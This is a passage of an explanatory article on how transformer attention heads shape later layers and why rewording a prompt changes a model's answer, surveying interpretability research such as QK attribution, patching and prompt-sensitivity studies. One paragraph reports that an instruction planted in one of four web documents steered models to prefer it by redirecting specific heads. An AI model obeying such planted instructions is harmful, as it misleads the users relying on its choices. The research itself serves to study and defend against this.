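# How attention to the prompt shapes later layers, and why wording changes a model's answer

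## How text in a prompt reaches the later layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Repeatedly picking one, appending it to the text and running the network again produces an answer. Almost all such models are transformers, an architecture dating from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains units called attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another. The information available to later layers depends on what the heads copy and from where.

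Two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers from the same model. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity and have several rival explanations for it. Judging between them requires knowing what a changed word alters inside the network and how that change reaches the answer. Most of the relevant experiments used small and mid-sized models whose weights are public. A few used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

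### From tokens to a prediction

A model given the prompt "Paris is in" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt probably has three. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. Each vector is a list of numbers, several hundred long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The network then runs one column of computation for each token position, side by side.

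Each layer adds to these vectors without overwriting them. The running total at a position is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The stream can carry many pieces of information at once because a single head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

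A layer does its work in two steps. The attention heads go first, and they move information between positions. Then an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without any input from the other positions. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, the MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

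where x is the vector at one position, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and g is a function that acts on each number separately. A simple choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The formula amounts to a bank of detectors. Each column of W_in is a pattern. The better x matches that pattern, the more strongly one neuron activates, and the more of the matching row of W_out goes into the residual stream. With ReLU, a neuron whose input is negative adds nothing at all.

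After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the one above "in", by an unembedding matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A good model puts a high probability on "France". (Transformers also normalise the vectors before each step, which complicates the algebra but not the picture.)

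When processing starts, the vector at the last position, above "in", holds no information about Paris. MLP layers process information within a position, and attention moves it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). So the MLP layers cannot supply information about Paris, and any that reaches the last position arrives through an attention head.

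A change of wording also affects the next word only through attention, unless it changes the last token. Suppose "Paris is in" becomes "Paris lies in". The vectors above "Paris" stay the same at every layer, because each position receives information only from itself and from earlier positions. The vector above the second word differs from the start. The vector above "in" starts the same in both prompts and then differs only because the attention heads add different information to it. This doesn't settle what changes in the heads, and the rival explanations disagree about that.

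### What an attention head computes

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream. At the position it is writing to, call it i, it computes a query, qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q. At every position j up to and including i it computes a key, kⱼ = xⱼ W_K, and a value, vⱼ = xⱼ W_V. The attention score for the pair is the product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the key's length d:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

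Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running over all positions up to i

Finally the head mixes the values in those proportions, passes the mixture through an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i:

headᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into W_Q W_Kᵀ, which they call the QK circuit and which determines how much any position attends to any other. The value and output matrices separately combine into W_V W_O, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

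They also suggest a thought experiment that separates the two. You run the model once and save every head's attention weights, then run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In a model that has only attention heads, the second run's logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the remaining complexity is in how the first run computed the attention weights.

Rewording a prompt can change what a head copies in two ways, and usually both happen to some degree. The new word may produce a different key, or lead to a different query later on, so that the head takes its information from a different position. The new word may also supply a different value, so that the head copies different information from the same position even if the weights stay the same. A large attention weight doesn't always mean that a position matters much, because heads often put much of their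 attention on a default token whose value vector is close to zero and so adds little to the head's output.

### A small example with numbers

Consider a head with two positions to draw on, with scores of 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e about 2.72, the weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 0.27. Let the values be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the output matrix pass them on unchanged. The head's output is then (0.73, 0.27). To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the addition to the residual stream, so that the next layer reads the head's output alone, and suppose that layer has a unit that computes

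ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2)

The unit outputs 0.73 − 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.26. If changing one word in the prompt swaps the two scores, the head's output becomes (0.27, 0.73), the sum inside the brackets is −0.66, and the unit outputs 0. The two values are the same as before, so the change in attention weights alone switches off this later unit.

A change smaller than a full swap can turn the unit off. With two positions, the difference between the attention weights equals tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between the scores, so the unit stays on only while Δ is above roughly 0.41. Narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output from 0.26 to 0.22, which might have little effect on a later layer. Narrowing it to 0.4 lowers the output to zero. If the gap were already just above 0.41, a small change would be enough to turn the unit off.

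An added word can lower the unit's output without changing either of the existing scores. Suppose a third token, such as a filler word, has a score of 2 and a value of (0, 0). Because the weights must sum to one, the first position's weight drops to 0.42 and the second's to 0.16, and the unit's output falls to 0.07.

The unit can also switch off when the attention weights stay the same. If the rewording changes the first value from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the head writes (0.37, 0.63) and the unit again outputs 0. The output alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred. A real model has many heads in every layer, and only measurement can show whether their shifts cancel or add up.

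### How heads in different layers combine

Every head reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so a head in a later layer works on vectors that earlier heads have already changed. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways this can affect the later head. In Q-composition, an earlier head has written to the position where the later head is writing, which changes the later head's query. In K-composition, the earlier head has written to a position that the later head might attend to, which changes that position's key. Both change where the later head attends. V-composition changes the value and leaves the attention weights alone, so the later head moves information that the earlier head had already moved from another position.

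The best-known case is the induction head, which the same group found in 2021 in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. Its job is to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Ivory Coast", and some paragraphs later the word "Ivory" comes up again. Two heads cooperate to predict "Coast":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "Coast" it writes, in effect, "the token before this was Ivory".
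2. In the second layer, at the new "Ivory", the induction head's query matches keys that carry exactly that note. It therefore attends to the first "Coast", a token that by itself has nothing in common with "Ivory".
3. The head's OV circuit copies what it finds there and raises the logit of "Coast".

Step 2 is K-composition, because the induction head can match the key at "Coast" only because of information the first layer added there. This was the only significant composition in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, and it involved a single first-layer head. They tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which word usually follows which are useless on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right earlier tokens. When a token has not occurred before, these heads attend to the start of the text and do nothing.

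*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) links these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Its causal evidence covers small attention-only models.

Later work restates the mechanism in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a recognisable property, such as "this token is a country". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes the previous-token head as turning a feature X into the feature prev(X), "the previous token was X". He describes the induction head's OV circuit as turning X into say(X), a feature that makes the model output X. This matters for wording because a feature can be active on many different words.

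Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly match literal tokens, while some heads in the middle layers match words across languages, antonyms, or "aunt" with "uncle". One head matches rhymes. From "gleam" at the end of a line of verse, it attends back to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matches the "ee" sounds. Its OV circuit then copies the line break just as a literal induction head would, so only the QK matching is looser. Replacing a word with a synonym would therefore stop a literal head from matching, but might make no difference to a looser one.

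The same work traces a case of composition in a production model from end to end. The text is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Ivory Coast once. A middle-layer head attends from "Ivory" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. It does so because an earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a", where the later head's key picks them up. The later head tends to attend between a place and something that does not belong with it. In 185 test sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time.

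Luger and colleagues then swapped "Ivory Coast" for "Zambia", so that the place now belonged, and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The weight was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, and the median across the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results show that one word can change a head's attention by most of its range, though the swap isn't an example of prompt sensitivity because it changes the meaning of the text. A table of which token attends to which would not have shown why the attention changed.

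### Patching, the logit lens and circuit discovery

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether an activation inside a model affects its output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. If the output shifts toward that of the other run, the activation carried information that made the difference. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". When the output of one MLP layer from the Paris run is inserted into the Rome run, the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". The effect is usually measured as the change in the difference between two logits, or as the distance between the output probability distributions with and without the patch. Replacing an activation with zeros or noise instead can push the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Later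 components also sometimes compensate for the change, which makes an important component look unimportant. Patching between two natural prompts avoids the first problem, so it is well suited to studying rewordings.

The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which ranks the words the model would favour if it stopped there. For the prompt "Paris is in", one could apply the lens to the last token at each layer and see where "France" rises in the ranking. In some models the lens returns implausible words, because the vectors in the middle layers are not in the form that the unembedding matrix requires. To address this, researchers train a small translation step for each layer, a method known as the tuned lens. Both lenses show what can be read from a vector, but patching is needed to test whether later layers use that information.

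Circuit discovery is the search for the attention heads, MLP layers and connections that account for a given behaviour. Researchers found the early circuits by hand. An algorithm called ACDC automates the search by removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal makes the model worse at the behaviour. This requires a run of the model for each connection. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection at once from two forward runs and one backward run. It relies on a linear approximation, so it can miss components that matter. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) work with features instead. They train a more interpretable replacement for the MLP layers and graph which features influence which others on a single prompt.

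To keep that graph linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights. Their graphs therefore show what moved from one position to another (the OV circuits), but not why the heads attended there (the QK circuits). In one of their examples, an 18-layer model is given the name of an invented National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". They guess that "National" acts mainly by steering attention, which the method cannot detect. If rewording a prompt changes the answer mostly through attention weights, a graph of this kind will miss most of the effect.

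### Prompt sensitivity and its measurement

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output or accuracy when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured sensitivity to formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar for generating prompt layouts with the same meaning, covering the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields, and the numbering style for multiple-choice options. They kept the instruction and worked examples fixed, varied only the layout, and defined the performance spread as the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst.

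Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each tested with ten randomly drawn layouts, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. These figures are lower bounds because ten layouts are a small sample. The spread remained substantial with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). It was even wider when the output had to begin with the exact expected answer, and researchers still dispute how much of the sensitivity is an artefact of such scoring rules.

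Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B scored at least two points apart under one layout, their order reversed by at least that much under a different layout about 14% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that some layouts are simply clearer than others.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how wording affects language models that grade other models' output. For example, they rephrased "Is the response understandable?" to ask whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, five such phrasings for each grading task, with randomness set close to zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

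When the prompt was held fixed, agreement between repeated runs was 0.89. Across phrasings, average agreement was 0.40 according to Subasic and colleagues' results table, though their text gives 0.24. On the question about understandable responses, agreement was 0.15 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.60 for GPT-oss-120B. Phrasings that a standard similarity measure rated as closer in meaning did not produce more consistent grades. Rephrasing also affects people, but much less. In an earlier study that Subasic and colleagues cite, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

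An average over a dataset can hide much of the effect of wording, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, broke down the variation question by question for four models from two families. On average, 54% of it came from the interaction between the template (the fixed wording around the question) and the particular question. The share was above 70% on two language-understanding tests, ANLI and WiC. A single template was rarely the best or the worst across all questions. Most of the variation therefore depends on which question a template surrounds, rather than on some templates being worse across the board. Any explanation based on attention, or on anything else inside the network, has to account for that.

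## The view that wording changes what attention selects

The most direct explanation of prompt sensitivity is that a change in wording changes what attention heads select. A new word has its own key, and through earlier heads it can also alter the keys and queries at later positions. Some heads then attend to different positions and copy different information. The layers above them may work exactly as before, but they receive different information and so produce a different answer.

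Two properties of attention make this view plausible. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a head that is nearly tied between two positions can switch from one to the other after a small change in either score. Each score is also a product of a query and a key, so a template word's effect on attention depends on the question. The same template could therefore lead a head to the right option in one question and a wrong option in another, which would fit Sadrieh's finding that most of the variation comes from particular pairings of template and question.

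Attention weights alone can't confirm this, because they show where a head attended but not which property of the two positions made it attend there.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues published a method for finding that property, which they call QK attribution. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The residual stream at position i then becomes

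xᵢ = Σₘ fₘ(i) uₘ + b + eᵢ

where uₘ is the direction of feature m, fₘ(i) is how strongly that feature is active at position i (zero for nearly all features), b is a constant vector, and eᵢ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

The attention score is bilinear: if one holds the key side fixed, it is linear in the query side, and the other way round. So one can put this sum in place of both vectors and multiply out:

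sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(i) fₙ(j) (uₘ W_Q W_Kᵀ uₙᵀ) + terms that contain b or e

The last bracket depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions. If it is positive, the pair of features raises the head's attention from i to j, and if negative, lowers it. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the score high. The terms with b also affect the score. When a key-side feature has a large product with the constant part of the query, the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current word is.

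The two-position example from the previous section, with scores of 2 and 1, shows how a paraphrase could act through these terms. Suppose the score of 2 consists of 0.8 from a constant term and 1.2 from one pair of features. If a rewording halves the activation of the query-side feature, the pair contributes 0.6 and the score drops to 1.4. If the other score stays at 1, the first position's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.60. The gap of 0.4 between the scores is just too small for the later unit in that example, so the unit switches off. A synonym that activated the same feature equally strongly would change nothing. On this account, a paraphrase matters only if it alters features that some head's QK circuit responds to.

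The method is laborious. Ameisen and colleagues, who had proposed the same decomposition for future work a few months earlier, warned that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. They see on the order of a hundred active features at each position, which would make about 10,000 pairs for one score in one head.

### Head loadings

Explaining an attention score is only useful if the head affected the answer. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a prompt, to trace effects on the answer, but they hold attention weights fixed. They call these graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts where the answer depends on where the heads attend. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku has to pick the year World War II ended and 1945 is option B, the graph traces its answer to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show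 why the model chose B over A or C. Graphs from circuit-tracer, an open tool, have the same gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains in its appendix that the direct effects in these graphs are exact but leave out how features influence attention patterns.

Kamath and colleagues therefore record, for every connection in a graph, how much each head contributed to it. They call this number a head loading. For a feature m at position j that influences a feature n at position i one layer later, the loading of a head is

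aᵢⱼ · fₘ(j) · fₙ(i) · (uₘ W_V W_O uₙᵀ)

A head's loading on a connection is large only if the head attends from position i to position j and its OV circuit turns feature m into something that points along feature n. A researcher can pick an important connection, find the heads with the largest loadings on it, and use QK attribution to see why those heads attended where they did.

The number of routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and computed connections only between neighbouring layers, so that no connection runs through a chain of heads. With this method, however, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt under study. This makes the method harder to use for studying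 paraphrases, which requires comparing prompts.

### Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first test prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The heads with high loadings got their scores from a general preference for names and a narrower match on names of aunts and uncles. This is broader than what a textbook induction head does, which would be to match the second "Aunt" against a record, stored at "Sally", that the previous token was "Aunt". Earlier heads had contributed to these scores by moving information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". They attended to "Aunt" because a first-name feature on the query side matched a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

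Kamath and colleagues then scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the important heads. This affected how much those heads attended to "Sally", but not what they would copy from it. The model stopped completing the sequence and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence for the selection account's central step, because the information was still in the prompt but the model did not use it.

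In a prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" and a second "Aunt Mary", two matches contributed independently to the attention score. A "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and the aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides matched each other. The cross terms between the two matches were weak, so a rewording that broke one match might still leave attention on the right word.

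In the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the model answers *grand*. An earlier forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, examined OV circuits in models of various sizes and found heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". An OV circuit can't explain why such a head is active in one sentence but not another. QK attribution identified a feature for "opposite" on the query side and a feature for adjectives on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" feature, the probability of *grand* fell considerably and the model began to predict *petit* or near-synonyms such as *faible*. Suppressing the adjective feature had a similar but smaller effect.

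For the question about World War II, the heads that carried "B" to the end of the prompt attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. They tended to do this somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added it to the tokens of option A or C. The model's answer changed in ways consistent with the proposed mechanism. They could only partly explain how the "correct answer" feature arises. It draws on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the rest of the path runs through the part of the activations that the autoencoders don't reproduce. If a paraphrase weakened the feature at that earlier stage, attention would pass on the resulting mistake but not cause it.

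The most detailed case is a yes-or-no prompt, "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that both answers depended on information from the word "banana", but that different heads carried it in each case. They named these concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this.

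"Banana" comes before the colour word, so its vectors are the same in both prompts, and the difference must arise at the colour word. In the QK circuits there, a yellow feature in the query and a banana feature in the key raise the score of the concordance heads and lower that of the discordance heads. A red feature in the query has the opposite effect. Both kinds of head read from much the same source, but the concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties and the discordance heads write one for discordant statements.

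To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, raising one red feature and lowering one yellow feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling the output of a single head was also enough to flip it. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest this may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while one sign of a mismatch is enough to reject it.

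The same heads also respond to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the query at "23" carries a feature for numbers that rise in steps of five, which matches the "5" but would not match a "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum first.

The paraphrase "Is yellow the color of a banana?" could be difficult for this circuit. It puts the colour before the fruit, so the query would now come from "banana" and the key from "yellow". Kamath and colleagues report no such test, so whether the same heads would produce the same answer is unknown.

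### What the same heads match in other text

A head's behaviour on one prompt can be a poor guide to what it does on others. Luger and colleagues examined heads of the same model across a broad sample of text, including the head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that most activated this head were multiple-choice questions. It also helped with sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. Its OV circuit always copied the content at the attended position. Its QK circuit matched two features, one marking content as relevant and a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

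Different features were active in each of these settings. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature and the features for other kinds of relevant content are nearly orthogonal, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A paraphrase might therefore activate a different feature for relevance and still produce almost the same key, so a change in wording may not redirect the head. Luger and colleagues think this head has a single general behaviour, unlike another head they studied, which has three unrelated ones. They checked only a handful of examples, though, and aren't fully convinced.

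The head that links a place to something that doesn't belong with it has a QK circuit with the opposite tendency. The researchers call the head's behaviour same-set suppression. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played in Madrid.

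The geometry of the queries and keys accounts for this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). After the query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. A country's own cities therefore get low scores and a foreign city stands out, as it did in 98% of the 185 test sentences. The drop in attention to "a" when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast" is consistent with this, since "a" carried Zambian features. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, where some examples contained places from only one region and others contained no places at all. Same-set suppression is therefore probably only part of what the head does.

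### Tests in open models

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split attention scores without a dictionary of features. They paired queries with keys that matched them in one chosen property, and paired the same queries with keys that did not. They then subtracted the average query-key product of the non-matching pairs from that of the matching pairs. The difference isolates the part of the query and key vectors through which that property affects the score. They applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct.

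Some prompts listed fruits, animals, vehicles and other items and then named a category. Certain heads attended to the items in that category. When Lee and colleagues swapped only the category component between the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal, attention moved from one to the other. Swapping a random component of the same size moved far less attention. But some attention stayed on the original item after the category swap, so the heads must also respond to properties that the method had not isolated.

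Other prompts stated which object was in which box and then asked, for example, which box held the jam. The heads used two cues, the identity of the word "jam" and the order in which the pairs had appeared. Exchanging the component for either cue moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Rewording a prompt to list the same facts in a different order would change the order component but leave the word match intact. In the example that Lee and colleagues broke down token by token, part of each score came from neither cue.

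The most complete causal chain comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used four-option factual questions that models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families all answered correctly after a neutral sentence. They then replaced the neutral sentence with a passage arguing for one of the wrong options. When a model switched to that option, they patched in activations from the neutral run, one component at a time. Patching most heads and MLP layers made almost no difference, but patching a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the support for the right answer. In the Llama model, the head with the strongest effect was in layer 17.

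These heads copy whichever option they attend to. In the Llama model, the layer-17 head's output falls into four separate clusters, one for each option. Successful persuasion made the output jump from one cluster to another, with no gradual loss of confidence. The head's OV circuit mapped the average vector of an option's tokens almost exactly onto that option's cluster, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Sun and colleagues also found a single direction in the option tokens' vectors that largely governs which option the head attends to. Shifting the vectors along that direction steered the model's choice. Earlier heads, which attend mostly to keywords in the persuasive passage, change the vectors in that direction.

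Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and it matches the selection account at every step. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when a model had to choose the best of four web documents and one contained an added instruction to prefer it. But both experiments add an argument or an instruction to the prompt, so they change much more than wording. The patching also covered only cases where the model had changed its answer, so it can't show how often such a passage redirects these heads without changing the answer.

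### Limits of the decomposition

QK attribution explains scores, but the head's output depends on weights, and a weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions. A position can lose attention because its own score fell or because another position's score rose. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but someone still has to look through them by hand to find which competitor mattered. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time, so they could not observe competition. They point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" simply by giving A's keys higher scores. Adding or removing an A when rewording the prompt would redirect such a head even if B were unchanged.

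Positional information is a second gap. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. This rotation affects the attention score but is not part of the residual stream that the features describe. Kamath and colleagues expect their method can accommodate it, but they left it out of their account of "Aunt Sally", where position would matter if the text had mentioned several aunts.

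Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, split each head's QK matrix into separate channels and work out what every earlier component contributed through each one. They then remove contributions, largest first, and recompute the full softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They count the removed contributions as the cause of the attention. Because the softmax includes the scores of all competing positions, a contribution counts only if it favours one position over the others. They also fold the positional rotation into the vectors before the analysis. Their method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce its contribution, and they set the threshold by a rule of thumb.

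Decomposing a single head cannot show how the rest of the network will react when that head changes. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. If so, a paraphrase that misdirects a few heads might not change the answer, and finding a redirected head would not be enough to explain why an answer changed.

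### From changed meaning to changed wording

The interventions show that redirected attention can change an answer, but they do not establish that it is the cause when two prompts with the same meaning get different answers. The prompts in these examples differ in meaning. Yellow and red bananas call for different answers, as do questions about an opposite and a synonym, and swapping Ivory Coast for Zambia changes what the text is about. A more direct test would take two prompts that mean the same but get different answers, patch only the attention weights from one into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match.

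The size of the change in score also matters. In the Zambia swap, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so its score dropped by about 4.3 relative to its competitors. If a paraphrase lowered the relative score by 0.6, as in the numerical example above, a weight of 0.87 would fall only to 0.79. A weight of 0.50 would fall to 0.35, which might be enough for another position to receive the largest weight. The account therefore depends on heads whose top scores are nearly tied, and these case studies don't measure how common such heads are on ordinary prompts.

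Franco and colleagues come closer to testing wording alone. In their sentences, two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere together and John then gives an object to someone, so the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They varied the surrounding words in 15 ways and put the two names in either order. In GPT-2 small, one late attention head moved the right name to the end of the prompt in both orders, but it used different signals to select it. When the recipient's name came second in the opening clause, four earlier heads had marked it as the second item of a pair, and the late head matched on that mark. When the name came first, the match relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

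In Pythia-160M, another small model, the surrounding words made more difference. Franco and colleagues compared a sentence about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". On the second, the model used an extra step at the final "to", possibly because "to" now occurred twice and the model had to tell the two apart. A language model wrote the descriptions of what the heads respond to, so the details are only suggestive.

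Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. In every case, a new wording changed why heads attended, but the answer stayed right. Changes in the input to QK circuits may be very common and mostly harmless, so finding one in a prompt that the model answered wrongly would be little evidence that it caused the error.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, also found limited effects. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", which the model can complete by repeating the false statement or recalling the fact. Some attention heads favour the false answer and others the true one. The researchers replaced "Redefine" with nine alternatives, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". None changed which answer the important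 heads supported, and the strength of that support varied only modestly. This stability is more striking because some of the openings differ in meaning as well as wording. But the researchers measured what each head added to the two answers' logits, so they could have missed small shifts in attention. A model as small as GPT-2 may also make little use of such an instruction.

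## How position in the prompt changes attention

Reordering a prompt can change the answer, even though the words stay the same and the meaning usually does too. Order is therefore a better test of the selection account than most of the examples so far, in which the meaning also changed.

### The causal mask

The causal mask restricts attention to earlier text, so the model can interpret a sentence using what came before it but not what comes after.

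Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much prompt order matters in multiple-choice reading tests. They gave 21 open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) a passage, a question and four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which is about the same as with no passage. When the passage comes last, the vectors at the option positions are the same whatever the passage contains, so the model can compare the options with the passage only at positions after the passage.

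Unfamiliarity with the passage-last format is a poor explanation for the gap between the two orders, because five worked examples in that format added only about 3 points. Forgetting the options by the end of the passage is also a poor explanation, because the models could repeat them at least as well as in the other order. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, had a gap of only 0.02 points.

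Ok and Lee then blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage in the passage-first prompts, and accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%. In the passage-last prompts, they patched in the option vectors from the passage-first run, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. These results are strong evidence that attention causes the difference in accuracy between two prompts with the same content. However, the block lowered accuracy by nearly twice the gap between the prompts, so it probably disrupted other things as well, and the patch recovered less than half of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points and requires no access to the model's internals.

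### Depth favours the start, distance favours the end

The mask also gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth. In a three-token prompt where every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can reach, the third position draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. In the second layer it attends to vectors that already contain much of the first token, so the shares become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. After three layers they are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

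Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this for networks that consist only of attention. They multiply the tables of attention weights from successive layers:

P = A⁽ᵗ⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾ A⁽⁰⁾

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the share of position i's content that comes from token j. After t layers, this share is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for every token after the first, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As layers are added, these shares shrink towards zero and the first token's share approaches one. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this process but doesn't stop it.

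Positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order, works against this. In a scheme called ALiBi, the model subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, which multiplies the attention weight by e^(−m) for each token of distance. With m = 0.1, inserting ten tokens between an instruction and the question cuts the instruction's weight, relative to tokens next to the question, to 37% of what it was. Llama and Qwen models use RoPE, the rotation described earlier. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE also makes attention decay with distance if a head relies on the slowest-rotating dimensions, but much more gradually, because these dimensions turn by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

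For ALiBi, the two effects combine so that a token x places back has a share proportional to

(number of routes through the layers) · e^(−mx)

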